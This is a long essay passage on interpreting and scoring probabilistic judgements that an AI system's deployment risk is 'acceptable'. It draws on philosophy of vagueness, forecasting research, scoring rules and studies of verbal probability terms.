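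Epistemicists believe that "acceptable" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Timothy Williamson, who developed the view, treats borderline cases as a special kind of unavoidable ignorance and keeps classical logic, in which every statement is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning in terms of margins for error. Someone who calls the highest acceptable rate acceptable is right only by luck, because they would say the same of the next rate up, so they don't know that it is acceptable. On this reading, 0.6 is a person's confidence that 0.5% lies on the acceptable side of the boundary. At best, that confidence is reasonable given how people use the word. An evaluator can check that the person's numbers are consistent with one another, but cannot compare them with the boundary.

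Supervaluationists think that the way people use a vague word leaves many sharp definitions, or sharpenings, admissible. "Acceptable" might mean "at most 0.3%" or "at most 0.8%", and a statement is true only if it is true under every admissible sharpening. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) gives each sharpening a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A statement's degree is the total weight of the sharpenings that make it true, so 0.6 is correct if the sharpenings that allow a rate of 0.5% carry 60% of the weight. An evaluator can list the sharpenings and check the sum, but somebody has to choose the weights. The paper lets the weights measure either how admissible the sharpenings are or how admissible people reasonably believe them to be. The second version gives a statement's "credibility", the degree to which one should accept it. Epistemicists can use credibility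 too, because a statement can be highly credible and still false.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington uses "verities", which Keefe (2021) describes in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* as degrees of closeness to clear truth. Verities obey the rules of probability. A verity of 0.6 is correct if the case is that close to being clearly acceptable. Keefe grants that a person's inclination to apply a word is a rough guide to the verity of a simple statement, but finds it a poor guide for compound ones. Edgington denies that verities are extra truth values and suggests that they can coexist with classical semantics. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities relate to truth values.

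The last reading treats 0.6 as a fuzzy degree of truth. Williams (2011) reports Smith's version in *Nicholas JJ Smith*: a word like "bald" is vague because, when two people have very similar hair, the statements that each is bald are very similar in how true they are. The statement "this rate is acceptable" would then be 0.6 true, but it is hard to say how an evaluator could check that. Decock and Douven complained in *What is Graded Membership?* that nobody had satisfactorily explained what such degrees are or described in detail how to determine them.

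### Whether a vague word names an event

Dubois and Prade objected to Cheeseman's formula P(young | x) on mathematical grounds. In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes, so if the outcomes are ages, "young" has to be a set of ages, such as 0 to 25. Once Mary's exact age x is known, it is either in that set or not, and P(young | x) can only be 1 or 0. Anyone who writes 0.6 is therefore not treating "young" as a standard event. Dubois and Prade read the number as a degree of truth. On their reading, if Mary is 30, she is partly young, and this involves no uncertainty.

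The objection is correct if only age can vary. The usual reply is to let the assessor vary too. Each outcome is then a pair consisting of an age and an assessor, and "the assessor calls this age young" is an ordinary event. Its probability given age 30 can be 0.6 because the assessor is still unknown after the age is fixed. Dubois and Prade accept this reply for Hisdal's share of people, and Coletti and Scozzafava include it in their definition of the event.

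The reply makes the number the probability that somebody calls Mary young, and a person who wanted to know whether she is young may feel that the subject has changed. But the reply removes a difficulty that Wright raises about measuring confidence in borderline cases. Theorists often measure a person's confidence by the bets they would accept, and Wright points out that a borderline case has no outcome to bet on. Two people could, however, bet on whether the next assessor will say "acceptable" and find out who won.

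### The argument from "fat and bald"

The best-known argument against calling the number a probability comes from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, sets it out with Schiffer's example of Tom Cruise, who loses one hair at a time and gains a little fat with each hair lost. Eventually he is borderline bald and borderline fat. An observer who can't weigh him or count his hairs considers two precise claims, that Tom weighs more than 220 pounds and that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. Suppose the observer gives each claim a probability of 0.6 and regards them as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the observer should lean towards accepting each claim but towards rejecting the combination.

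If the precise claims are replaced with "Tom is fat" and "Tom is bald", an observer who hesitantly accepts each will probably accept "Tom is fat and bald" with about the same hesitation, and this does not seem irrational. Schiffer concludes that vague statements call for a special kind of partial belief that follows the rules of fuzzy logic. Under these rules, "or" takes the larger of the two degrees and "and" takes the smaller, so "Tom is fat and bald" gets 0.6.

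MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, makes the same contrast with two coins. If both are fair, one should believe to degree 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. But if the first is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, it does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second old. Wright credits Elia Zardini with observing that Schiffer's point stands even if confidence in the combination falls, as long as it falls by appreciably less than multiplication requires.

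Wright uses the example to argue against epistemicism. If "fat" and "bald" had sharp but hidden boundaries, all four claims about Tom would be uncertain in the same way, and people should multiply in every case. But his later paper weakens this evidence by describing a man who is convinced of epistemicism and does multiply, and who therefore rejects some combinations of borderline claims without rejecting either part. Wright thinks the man has made a philosophical mistake but understands the vague words perfectly well. So the reluctance to multiply is not part of knowing what "fat" and "bald" mean, and an epistemicist can answer that most people are reasoning badly.

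### What the minimum rule gets wrong

The fuzzy rule works poorly for connected statements. The table compares it with probability in five cases, using illustrative figures for the individual parts.

| Combined statement | Degrees of the parts | Minimum rule | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom is fat and Tom is bald | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 if independent |
| He is awake and he is asleep | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
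| The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The first cube is red and warm | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The second cube is red and warm | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 if independent |

Iacona and Iaquinto take the second case from Williamson. A man drifting off to sleep may be borderline awake and borderline asleep, but he has no chance of being both. The minimum rule gives "He is awake and he is asleep" too high a degree because it uses only the degrees of the two statements, not how they are related. "He is awake or he is asleep" gets too low a degree, only 0.5, although it seems plainly true.

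The example of the two men, both borderline tall, is Keefe's, and MacFarlane adds the numbers. Under Schiffer's rules, one should believe to degree 0.4 that both men are tall, and also to degree 0.4 that the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not.

The cube example is based on Wright's imagined piece of metal, which is borderline red and borderline warm. The first cube is plainly red and borderline warm, while the second is borderline in both respects. Someone asked to fetch a red, warm cube would presumably choose the first, but the minimum rule gives no reason to prefer it.

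Schiffer's theory also has to handle people who are unsure about both the facts and how the word applies, as safety evaluators normally are. He divides a person's attitude to a claim into four amounts that must add up to 1: ordinary confidence for and against the claim, and vagueness-related confidence for and against it. MacFarlane tests this on someone who doesn't know how many hairs Frank has or how tall Mary is. For "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", the rules that Schiffer's examples suggest give ordinary confidence of 0.06 for and 0.44 against, and vagueness-related confidence of 0.26 for and 0.21 against, which add up to 0.97 instead of the required 1. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between two kinds of partial belief compelling, but he concludes that Schiffer has only hinted at the norms that govern the second kind.

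### Edgington's defence of the probability rules

Edgington avoids the bad results by using conditional verities. The conditional verity of B given A is the value B would have if people decided to count A as definitely true. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A. In the example, "the shorter man is tall" has verity 0.4. If the shorter man counts as tall, the taller man must too, so the conditional verity of "the taller man is tall" is 1 and "both are tall" gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The conditional verity of "the taller man is not tall" is 0, so "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" gets 0.4 × 0 = 0.

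In the first of these cases, and for the panel's figures, the probability rule gives the same answer as the minimum rule. Every assessor who accepts a rate of 1% also accepts 0.5%, so the probability that a randomly drawn assessor accepts both is the smaller of 0.60 and 0.30.

If two claims are unrelated, counting one as true doesn't change the other's value, so Edgington's rule just multiplies the two values. She therefore has to accept 0.36 for "Tom is fat and bald". The cubes example gives this some support, because being borderline on two counts does seem worse than being borderline on one.

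Verities also offer a way to explain what goes wrong in the sorites argument. In a valid argument, the conclusion's verity can fall short of 1 by no more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Ten premises with verity 0.9 can therefore have a conclusion with verity 0. In the argument about harmful-answer rates, each conditional premise is almost clearly true, but the tiny shortfalls add up to nearly 1 over thousands of steps.

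Keefe objects that this explanation works only when someone lists the steps one by one. People also find it compelling that a rate 0.01 percentage points above an acceptable rate is always acceptable. This general premise has a verity of 0, so being nearly true can't be the reason people accept it. Edgington treats the individual steps as basic. Keefe replies that nobody has considered most of them, and that people accept each one because they already believe that such a small difference can't matter.

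### Where the degrees might come from

Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington doesn't explain what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities. They derive the degrees from the way people organise concepts. Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers ask people how similar various items are and build a "similarity space", a kind of map on which similar items lie close together.
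2. They locate the typical examples of each concept. People usually regard several shades of blue as typical, so each concept has a region of typical points.
3. They pick one typical point for each concept and assign every item to the concept whose point is nearest. This divides the map with sharp boundaries.
4. They repeat this for every possible choice of typical points. An item's degree of membership is the share of the resulting divisions that place it under the concept.

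In Douven's illustration, four concepts have two typical points each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 divisions. One item falls under a given concept in 8 of them, so its degree is 1/2. Another item has a degree of 1/4.

Such shares obey the probability rules for the same reason that shares of assessors do. No single division places an item under both blue and green, so the share of divisions that do is 0. But the derivation does not explain Schiffer's intuition. If the colour and temperature divisions vary independently, a cube that is red in half of the colour divisions and warm in half of the temperature divisions is both red and warm in a quarter of the combinations.

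The procedure has matched people's judgements well in experiments. Douven and colleagues located the typical blues and greens, calculated degrees of blueness for three series of shades, and found that the results closely matched participants' judgements. In another experiment, more than 1,000 people rated the similarity of 49 container shapes. The calculated degrees to which the shapes were bowls or vases fitted the judgements of over 500 participants in a later study. A degree of 0.6 therefore has a meaning that researchers can test, at least for colours and containers. To use the procedure for "acceptable", an evaluator would need a similarity space of deployments and agreement on which of them are typically acceptable. Both would be much harder to get than they are for colours.

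### When the minimum rule is a result of probability

Lawry (2014) shows in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* that the minimum rule can arise from probabilities. He allows a statement to be true, false or borderline, and assigns probabilities to different interpretations of the language. A statement's degree is the probability that it is true plus half the probability that it is borderline.

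Suppose there are two interpretations of "fat" and "bald". Under the sharper one, which has probability 0.2, Tom is definitely both. Under the vaguer one, which has probability 0.8, he is a borderline case of both. If a borderline case counts as 0.5, "Tom is fat" gets 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and so does "Tom is bald". "Tom is fat and bald" is true under the sharper interpretation and borderline under the vaguer one, so it also gets 0.6, which is the answer Schiffer wanted.

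Lawry proves that the minimum rule always holds if the interpretations differ only in how sharp they are, so that each sharper one keeps all the definite verdicts of the vaguer ones and settles only borderline cases. He also proves the converse, that any set of degrees obeying the fuzzy rules comes from exactly one sequence of such interpretations. If the interpretations are classical or supervaluationist, the minimum rule holds only for part of the language.

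This result has the usual drawback that a contradiction can get a value above zero. "Tom is bald and not bald" gets 0.4, half the probability that he is borderline. This doesn't trouble Lawry much, because he regards the rules for "and" and "not" as conventions for talking about borderline cases. He cites an experiment by Ripley, who showed people a circle at various distances from a square and asked whether they agreed that the circle both was and wasn't near the square. Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive, but there was some evidence that people accept such contradictions more readily in borderline cases.

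Lawry's condition rules out the minimum rule as a general method for a panel, because some assessors may call a rate acceptable while others call it unacceptable, and sharpening cannot turn one definite verdict into its opposite.

For a panel, the answer to the "fat and bald" question depends on how far the two verdicts overlap. Suppose 12 of 20 people call Tom fat and 12 call him bald. If they are the same 12, then 0.6 of the panel calls him both. If the two verdicts are unrelated, the expected share is 0.36, about 7 people. The smallest possible overlap is 4 people, or 0.2. All three results obey the probability rules, but multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives the right answer only in the second case. People who use one word loosely may well use the other loosely too, which could explain part of Schiffer's intuition. It can't explain all of it, because Schiffer's observer is one person who regards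 the two claims as independent.

### Why 0.60 and not 0.62

If nobody can say where "acceptable" ends, it seems odd that anyone could say it applies to degree 0.60 and not 0.62. This is higher-order vagueness again, applied to the number. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that a theory with infinitely many truth values replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, and the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Encyclopedia also offers a possible reply, which is that modelling a circle with a few straight lines is a bad idea, but the model improves as lines are added.

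Douven treats exact degrees as an idealisation of this sort. People are unsure about the precise structure of their own concepts, so he does not expect a borderline shade to seem blue to one exact degree. His model still has a sharp line between clear and borderline cases, but the degree changes so little across that line that nobody would notice.

The objection about false precision is weaker when the number comes from a count. Twelve of 20 is exactly 0.60, and a panel of that size could not have produced 0.62. The uncertainty is in how well the panel represents other assessors. If the 20 are a random sample from a large group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the group's share runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. An evaluator can narrow the interval by asking more people.

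Some theorists recommend a range instead of a single number for a degree that isn't a count. Dubois and Prade compare a coin that nobody has tested with one that has landed heads in half of a million tosses. Giving both coins a probability of 0.5 would not show this difference in evidence. They would give the untested coin a range from 0 to 1 and the tested coin a range narrowed to 0.5. They concede that a single distribution may be more useful for making a decision than for describing what someone knows.

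Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, uses a range for a different purpose. The lower end is the probability that a statement is true, the upper end is the probability that it is not false, and the gap between them is the probability that the case is borderline. If the three panel members who said "neither" meant the rate was borderline, the range for "acceptable" runs from 12/20 to 15/20, or 0.60 to 0.75.

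For Dubois and Prade, a range from 0 to 1 means that nobody knows anything about the case, but for Lawry the same range can mean that everyone is certain the case is borderline. More testing might help only in the first situation, so a range without an explanation can mislead readers about what to do next.

Ranges don't remove the original complaint either. Someone who finds 0.60 too exact can ask why the range starts at 0.55 and not 0.56, and giving each endpoint its own range would raise the same question. Wright also raises a problem for Lawry's version by arguing that no case in a sorites series obliges a competent speaker to withhold a verdict. If he is right, "neither" is only one of the permissible answers, and the width of the panel's range measures how many people chose it, not a definite class of borderline cases.

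### Which reading to declare

It is best for a deployment report to state that it uses the first reading, in which 0.60 is the probability that an assessor drawn from a named group calls the risk acceptable at the stated rate. An assessor's verdict is an ordinary event, so the rules of probability apply, and outsiders can repeat the poll. The evaluator doesn't have to settle whether "acceptable" has a hidden boundary. The drawback is that the number only describes people's verdicts. If epistemicists are right that a hidden boundary exists, a unanimous panel could still be wrong. A panel of the developer's own staff could also be unanimous for poor reasons.

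When a single assessor supplies the number, the report also has to state which question the assessor answered. The assessor might think that a rate of 0.5% fits the word "acceptable" only to degree 0.5, but predict that 90% of colleagues would accept it. Both answers are sensible, but only the prediction can be compared with a later poll.

The plainest way to report a panel's judgments is to give the full count of 12 "acceptable", 5 "unacceptable" and 3 "neither". A reader can then work out the 0.60, the range up to 0.75 and the uncertainty from asking only 20 people.

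## Posing the question so that it can be answered and scored

Suppose an assessor says there is a 0.7 probability that a chat assistant's risk is acceptable. Unlike a 70% forecast of rain, this estimate can't be scored against what happens later. The assistant may run for a year without serious harm because the company was lucky, even though the risk was unacceptable. If somebody is hurt, the risk may still have been acceptable, because accepting a risk means accepting that harm sometimes follows.

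Without outcomes, an evaluator can't tell careful assessors from careless ones or reward anyone for extra effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with public policy. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, so forecasters who estimate such figures never learn how accurate they were.

### A precise proxy or a verdict

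An evaluator can replace the vague word with something observable, so that anyone can check the result. For example, "Is the risk acceptable?" might become "Will an outside audit on 1 March find a harmful-answer rate below 1%?"

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute turned vague prompts, such as "major progress" in understanding how models work internally, into proxy questions that could be resolved without dispute. The writers drafted several versions of each question and asked how much of the original idea each version captured, how easily someone could check it and how much effort it demanded of forecasters. They also imagined cases that would meet the wording but miss the idea, and the reverse. A worry about AI shutting people out of ordinary life became a list of thresholds, including AI systems preventing at least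 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. If the figure were 4%, that threshold would not be met, though the original worry would plainly apply.

A proxy can also diverge from what people care about. The experiment in *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects* (2020) was about the impact of small charitable projects, but forecasters predicted upvotes, the approving votes readers give online posts, because these are easy to count and forecast. A forecaster who predicts upvotes well may only be good at predicting popularity.

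The other repair keeps the word "acceptable" and defines the event as an assessor's verdict. The question becomes: "Will an assessor drawn at random from this list of 20, after eight hours with the evidence file, answer 'acceptable', rather than 'unacceptable' or 'neither'?" This gives evaluators a usable version of Coletti and Scozzafava's idea that the event is somebody's claim. The question has to specify who judges, what they see, how long they have, which answers they may give and when the answer is due.

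The question writer also has to specify whether the event is one assessor's verdict or the panel's. Suppose 60% of a large pool of assessors would accept a harmful-answer rate of 0.5%. The probability that a randomly drawn assessor accepts it is 0.60, but the probability that a majority of 20 such assessors accept it is about 0.76. A forecaster who estimates one of these probabilities when the other event is scored will look badly calibrated.

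Proxies sometimes include verdicts too. One of the institute's questions was whether "aligned" AI with very broad abilities would exist by 2070, where "aligned" means roughly that the system does what people intend. The criteria included test results, but also surveys showing that experts believed the AI was aligned.

A proxy is better when there is a well-founded number to put in it. For "acceptable" there usually isn't one, and a verdict at least addresses the original question. Verdicts also help in estimating P(A | x), because a panel can judge invented cases. The evaluator can write one file in which the rate is 0.1% and another in which it is 1%, and collect verdicts on both, even though the real system has only one rate.

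The files have to state what else changes with the rate. In an example from Karger and colleagues, someone asked to predict deaths "if the government mandates masks" may give a higher figure than without a mandate, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to mandate them when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, an assessor who reads that a system has a 2% rate may infer that its developer was careless in other ways. If the evaluator wants a judgement of the rate alone, the file should say that everything else stays the same.

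### Predicting verdicts that the panel may never give

Having 20 assessors spend eight hours each on a case takes 160 hours, and a company may have dozens of cases to judge. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, proposed "prediction-augmented evaluation" for this sort of problem. His example is a reviewer whose ratings of research papers everyone trusts but who has time for only a few. Other people predict her ratings of 100 papers, and at the end of the month she rates ten chosen at random. The predictors don't know which ten she will rate, so they have a reason to try hard on all 100. Because she rates so few, she can spend perhaps 40 hours on a paper instead of four.

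The random choice is important because, if the reviewer picked the papers herself, predictors could guess which ones would interest her and neglect the rest. Suppose an evaluator wants a panel's view of four harmful-answer rates at each of three levels of severity. Forecasters could predict all 12 verdicts, and the panel could judge only three cases chosen at random.

A later exploratory experiment tried the idea on historical claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for fact-checking books, took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those of continental Europe did. She spent three minutes on a first guess about each claim. Forecasters then gave a probability distribution for where she would place each claim on a scale from 0% to 100% after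 about 45 minutes of research. She researched eight of the claims, drawn at random, for six hours in total. While she worked, she could read the forecasters' sources and arguments but not their predictions or opinions, which the organisers had removed. She saw those afterwards and changed none of her verdicts.

Two groups took part. The first was 19 people from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments. They received a base sum plus a payment based on how far they beat the group's combined forecast, and the organisers later doubled the payments because the rule was too harsh. The second group was workers hired through an online platform at about $15 an hour, with $35 bonuses for the best three.

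The organisers used a logarithmic score, on which 0 is perfect. The first group's average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The hired workers and Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses both scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. Most of the first group's improvement on her guesses came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers estimated that the group's time cost 20% more than hers, and that the group produced about 73% as much value per unit of cost as she would have produced directly.

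People who were interested in forecasting predicted a careful judge's verdicts quite well, but the experiment did not show that predicting them saves money. She judged eight of the ten claims, but any saving would come from judging a small fraction of a long list. The comparison between the groups is also unfair to the hired workers, who put in less effort and did not know whose verdicts they were predicting. The interested forecasters' arguments may have influenced the verdicts, since the judge read them before judging. In two smaller, earlier trials, the predictions of her verdicts were poor.

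*Forecasting Social Science*, by DellaVigna and Vivalt, provides broader evidence that people can anticipate research findings. It analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effect sizes on average, but the average forecast still predicted the results well. Those results came from data, though, and nobody has shown that forecasters do as well at predicting whether a panel will judge deployment readiness "acceptable".

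### The Brier score

Once there is a verdict, the evaluator can score the forecast. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, one of the simplest proper rules, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the verdict is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no.

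Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of "acceptable" is 0.7. The table gives the penalties for four numbers she might report. The last column shows her expected penalty if the evaluator did not square the difference.

| Reported | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Expected Brier | Expected plain difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
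| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

She does best under the Brier score by reporting 0.7. The plain difference is not a proper scoring rule, because she does best under it by claiming to be certain.

A single verdict depends partly on luck. If the whole panel votes, the evaluator can score the forecast against every member and take the average. With 12 of 20 saying "acceptable", a forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25, and a forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.24. The lowest possible error is 0.24 on a panel split this way and 0 on a unanimous panel, so evaluators should compare forecasters only on the same cases.

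The way forecasters are paid can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. If only the top three win a prize, a forecaster with little chance of winning may gain by exaggerating. Paying people for outperforming the group, as the history experiment did, gives them a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

### Rewarding the panel's mistakes

Forecasters who want a good score have to predict the panel's verdict, including its errors. Suppose a forecaster notices that the software grading the assistant's answers missed harmful ones in Portuguese. She thinks the risk is unacceptable, but she also thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the panel will overlook the problem and say "acceptable". She gets her best expected score by reporting 0.9.

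Karger and colleagues studied a close relative of this method. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn rewards for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. They list four ways it can go wrong:

- Forecasters may copy a bias that they expect the other group to have.
- They may ignore information that they think the other group lacks.
- They may be lazy, if they expect the others to be lazy too.
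- Friends in different groups may agree on their answers in advance.

The researchers' main remedy is to recruit people with strong records, whom others will expect to be accurate. They also suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation is much less useful for a panel of engineers from the same company, because they are likely to miss the same things.

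In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group could win prizes for forecasting close to the actual outcomes, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The main measure was the standardised error of each person's middle estimate, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the first group and −0.52 for the second (p = 0.40), compared with −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's whole distribution, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

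The result is encouraging because people worked about as hard to match a good panel as to match the facts. But every question in that experiment had a true answer, which the panel was also trying to find, so the researchers could check how close everyone came. Whether a deployment is "acceptable" may have no true answer, and then nobody could measure how far a panel's mistakes mislead its forecasters.

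An evaluator can limit the damage by asking each forecaster both to predict the panel's verdict and to give her own, and by scoring only the prediction. A forecaster who predicts the panel well but keeps disagreeing with it probably understands its reasoning and may have seen something it missed. The panel can then read her argument before it votes, though this brings back the risk that forecasters influence the verdicts they are predicting.

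### Choosing the precise condition

So far the condition x has been a harmful-answer rate, but an evaluator has to choose the condition, and some are much more useful than others. Testers should be able to find out whether it holds, though whether a given benchmark really measures it is a separate problem. The condition should not itself be vague, and its values should cover the range in dispute. In the panel of 20, 18 assessors accepted a rate of 0.1% and one accepted 2%, so questions about 0.3% and 0.7% would show where the panel divides, while questions about 0.001% or 60% would waste time. The condition should also leave out as little relevant evidence as possible. In the example of the poison instructions, the rate alone left out too much.

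Each fact added to the condition multiplies the cases to judge, so an evaluator needs to find the few facts that matter most. McCaslin and colleagues tested a method for finding them, called conditional trees. They applied it to a precise question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, rather than to a vague criterion.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After estimating the probability of extinction, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that estimate considerably. For example, someone might say her estimate would double if a certain kind of accident happened by 2030. A team wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers to choose a shortlist. The forecasters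 then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how probable extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how far a question's answer would move a person's estimate on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference from the website questions was not statistically significant.

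Interviews therefore look like a promising way to find conditions, though the evidence is thin. The websites' questions were chosen for the comparison because many people had answered them, and they may not have been written with extinction in mind. With only eight forecasters, one person's strong opinion could push a question up the ranking. Even the best question would resolve only about 6% of their uncertainty on average. The measure also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the outcomes are known. The work was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter versions with one or two questions per interview.

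A simplified version of the measure, the average shift in the probability of acceptance, works for deployments. In the earlier example, that probability was 0.69 before anyone knew the assistant's exact rate. Learning the rate would move it to 0.90 with probability 0.5, to 0.60 with probability 0.3 and to 0.30 with probability 0.2. The average shift is 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.21. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the harmful answers include poison instructions, which would lower the probability of acceptance from 0.69 to 0.32. Before anyone checks, that probability is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.653, and reading the transcripts would shift it by only about 0.07 on average. By this measure, the rate is the better condition. But unlikely discoveries score low even when they would reverse a decision, and in safety work those are often the ones to look for. An evaluator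 should list these separately.

McCaslin and colleagues also used a consistency check that any evaluator can copy. The probability of an outcome can't be lower than the probability of a condition multiplied by the probability of the outcome given that condition. If an assessor assigns probability 0.6 to a rate below 0.5% and 0.9 to acceptance given such a rate, her overall probability of acceptance must be at least 0.54. Their survey prompted people to revise answers that broke this rule.

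### Asking for a probability or for a cut-off

An evaluator can fix a rate and ask for the probability of "acceptable" at that rate, or ask for the rate at which the assessor would stop saying "acceptable". The second question is quicker, because one cut-off implies a verdict at every rate. But an assessor may be unsure of her cut-off, and a single figure doesn't show that doubt.

The assessor can give a spread of cut-offs instead of a single one. Fleiner and Vennekens's *Methods to Effectively Communicate Verbal Probability Expressions in Human-AI Teams* describes two suitable methods from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of procedures for interviewing experts. In the quartile method, the assessor names three values that divide her uncertainty into four equally likely parts. If she says 0.3%, 0.6% and 1%, there is a 75% chance that her cut-off is above 0.3%, so P(A | x) is 0.75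 at 0.3%, 0.50 at 0.6% and 0.25 at 1%. In the roulette method, she distributes chips over ranges of values to show where she thinks her cut-off lies. If she puts six of her ten chips on cut-offs above 0.5%, P(A | x) at 0.5% is 0.6.

Both methods assume that each assessor has a single cut-off, so they fail when harms vary in severity as well as rate. Questions about fixed cases still work then, and each answer corresponds to a verdict that the evaluator can collect and score. Fixed cases also reveal inconsistency, for instance when someone accepts a harm rate of 1% but rejects 0.5%.

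People often make such slips when they give several related numbers. Karger and colleagues asked for values at fixed probabilities, such as the number of cases for which there was a 5% chance that the true figure was lower. They excluded 72 people who gave these values in an impossible order on at least two questions. A sensible compromise is to ask about fixed cases in random order, then ask for a cut-off and have the assessor resolve any conflict.

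### Words or numbers

Many assessors would rather say "likely" than 0.7, but they usually prefer to hear numbers from others. Fleiner and Vennekens call this the preference paradox. But readers disagree about what the words mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that had asked people to put numbers on such terms. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" 10%, but the answers varied widely within and between studies. According to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person is fairly consistent, so one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Some studies dispute that consistency.

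Official definitions of probability words also differ. "Likely" means 66–90% in the European Food Safety Authority's table and 55–80% in the standard for American intelligence reports. A probability of 60% is therefore "likely" under the American standard but "about as likely as not" under the European one.

Many people also ignore the tables. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With no guidance, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised this only to 39%, and fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. Readings of "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 13 for "likely".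 This is a problem for safety reports because most of the harms they cover are expected to be unlikely.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people interpreted the same probability phrase as a higher number when the consequences were more severe, even with the event's usual frequency held constant. "An unlikely leak of pathogen instructions" may therefore sound more probable than "an unlikely rude reply", even if the assessor means the same number by both.

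Language models often attach different probabilities than people do to the same words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions and used them to convert models' words into confidence scores. The scores usually helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems they did worse than chance. An evaluator who uses models as assessors should therefore not translate their words into probabilities with a table made for people.

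The safest format is a number for a stated event, with a word after it if readers want one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which the order mattered. When "unlikely" stood alone or came before "20% chance", people tended to pick outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it. When "20% chance" came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident, but when forecasts are numerical, an evaluator can measure this by comparing an assessor's past forecasts with the verdicts that followed.

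## Collecting and pooling judgements from experts and language models

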